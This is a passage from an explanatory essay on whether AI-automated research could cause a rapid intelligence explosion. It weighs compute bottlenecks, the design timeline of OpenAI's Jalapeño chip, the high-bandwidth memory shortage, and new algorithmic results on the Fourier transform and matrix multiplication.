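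| ρ | Maximum pace if α = 0.5 | If α = 0.8 | If α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 times | 1.25 times | 5 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times | 1.7 times | 56 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times | 3 times | 3,100 times |
| −0.1 | 1,024 times | 9 times | 9.8 million times |

The maximum is low, even at Davidson's preferred values of ρ, if AI research today is mainly short of computing power, and very high if it is mainly short of good researchers. The formula therefore shows what the two sides disagree about, but it can't settle the argument.

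There is little direct evidence. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips from 2014 to 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that computing power and labour can easily replace each other. But the largest models grew, so the price of an experiment near their scale rose faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they found almost no substitution. They had only 27 data points and had to assume that every company kept the same ratio of research computing to training computing.

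A case between these two extremes also weakens the feedback. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of two thirds and labour one third. With these weights, ten times as many researchers increase effective research effort only about 2.2 times (10^(1/3)). This cuts r to about a third of its value and puts it below 1.

Anson Ho raises another difficulty in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which is that some improvements work much better at large scale. In one set of experiments, replacing an older kind of network with a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the training computation needed by a factor of 6.3 on small runs and 26 on runs 30 times larger. Some of what looks like progress in software may therefore come from building bigger computers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance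 capabilities?* reports a similar finding from a University of Chicago team, that the most important past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test.

Davidson replies that software progress hasn't slowed, even though training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, making experiments near the largest scale scarcer. This is a good argument against the strongest form of the bottleneck claim, but a weaker one against Ho's version, because the growth of training runs could itself have produced much of the measured software progress.

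The two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that effective training computation grows 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. Ho, who expects strong bottlenecks, still puts the chance of a similar outcome at about 15%. If developers used such a gain entirely to shrink a model, it would run about 18 times faster under the fourth-root rule.

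Hardware also sets a final limit on the feedback loop. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concede that signals travel through existing hardware at a finite speed, and that software can't improve faster than the hardware can implement the improvements. They expect the first systems that can automate AI research to be far below this limit.

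A rough calculation supports them. One pass through the 126-layer model from the earlier example takes at least half a millisecond if each exchange between chips takes a microsecond. A training step also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as long, so the whole step takes at least 1.5 milliseconds. At that speed, an experiment with 100,000 steps would take two and a half minutes. Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take three months or more, which is about 50,000 times as long. Most of that time goes to arithmetic, so computing power would limit research long before signal speed did.

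### How strong the feedback is now

In 2026, AI systems took over a growing share of AI research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August, up from 1% in March.

That doesn't yet seem to be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would speed up without more staff or chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) measured AI capability with an index that combines many tests. They calculated that, for this to happen, each one-point gain would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they roughly estimated that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising.

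Computing power isn't fixed in practice either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold per year, so part of the debate is whether manufacturers can sustain that growth.

### What Jalapeño shows about lead times

OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is the clearest example so far of AI helping to build the hardware it runs on. According to OpenAI, its models helped the team go from initial design to tape-out in nine months. The Tom's Hardware article *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time for such a chip at 18 to 24 months, but notes that Broadcom, OpenAI's partner, also saves time by reusing parts of earlier designs. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months from when OpenAI hired the first team members.

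OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had also shrunk the chip's matrix-multiplication circuits by 10% and another set of arithmetic circuits by 8%. AI-written programs for selected parts of one model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than those by human experts.

Serving one user at a time, the finished chip produced 694 tokens per second on Kimi K2.5, compared with 182 on Nvidia's GB300. On the smaller GPT-OSS 120B, it produced 1,459, compared with 535 on the GB200. Its clock runs at only 1.7 GHz, so the gain came mainly from cutting delays in memory access and communication. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same generation of memory as their chip.

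But the factory has not sped up in the same way. Tape-out was in November 2025, and most of the chips will arrive about two years later:

| | Design | Tape-out to most output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual design time | 18–24 months | 24 months | 42–48 months |
| Jalapeño | 9 months | 24 months | 33 months |
| Instant design | 0 months | 24 months | 24 months |

Cutting the design time by at least half therefore delivered the chips only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast, and cutting it to zero would have delivered them at most twice as fast. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) also reports that Jalapeño isn't designed for training, so OpenAI will still depend on other companies' chips to train its models.

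### The memory shortage

Each Jalapeño chip needs 216 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is in short supply. Analysts estimate that manufacturers will meet only about 60% of demand for it by the end of 2027, as Maruccia reports in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*. SK Hynix, which supplies Nvidia, warned in October that the wider memory shortage could last through 2030. It has already committed more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to Ganglani (2026) in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*. The company's chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year, as Roach reports in *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage* (2026).

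Others expect the memory shortage to end sooner. According to Chee, a researcher at the analysis firm Counterpoint told Nikkei Asia that supply and demand should return to normal in 2028. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' fears of oversupply. The later date deserves some scepticism because a memory maker has reasons to predict lasting demand for its products, but even the optimists don't expect normal supply before 2028.

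The shortage limits how many fast machines companies can build, but not how fast each one runs. It also makes speed more expensive. An operator who runs GB300 chips at their fastest setting gives up about 99% of the tokens they could produce, which could have served waiting customers. Cerebras, Groq and Taalas partly avoid the problem because they keep models on the processor itself.

The memory shortage supports the view that AI research will hit bottlenecks. Automated researchers can't run more experiments by redesigning a chip if nobody can supply the memory it needs, though they can look for experiments that use less memory.

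### Algorithms that need less arithmetic

Better algorithms can compensate for a hardware shortage by reducing the amount of computation needed. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* describes two examples that OpenAI's models found in 2026.

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies. The standard method takes about n log n operations for n data points. In November, OpenAI published a faster method and a lower limit on the work any method needs. Andreas Maier reports in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) that a computer-checked proof shows this minimum is proportional to n√(log n) in the standard model of such calculations. For a million points, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the best method might cut the work by a factor of four or five, depending on its fixed overhead.

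That saves total work but doesn't shorten the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must run one after another. Every output of the transform depends on all million inputs. If each operation combines two numbers, 20 rounds can combine at most 2²⁰, or about a million, so any method needs at least 20 rounds. The standard method already takes about that many when it has enough processors.

The other example is matrix multiplication, which matters more for AI. The textbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ operations. In October, OpenAI showed that methods can get arbitrarily close to n^2.25, and in November it published a proof that no exact method can do better. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun disagrees and puts the best possible exponent at 2. For matrices with 16,384 rows, n³ is about 1,400 times n^2.25, but methods of this kind often have so much overhead that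 they are no faster at practical sizes. NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* notes that the result won't make existing AI tools suddenly faster.

Even a practical version would do little to speed up text generation for a single user. When a model writes a token for one user, it multiplies each matrix by a single list of numbers, not by another matrix, so the new method doesn't apply. Arithmetic takes only 0.14 of the 42 milliseconds that an H100 needs per token in the earlier example, so eliminating it would make the model just 0.3% faster. A practical method would be much more valuable in training, where chips constantly multiply large matrices together, and could let researchers run more experiments on the chips they already have.
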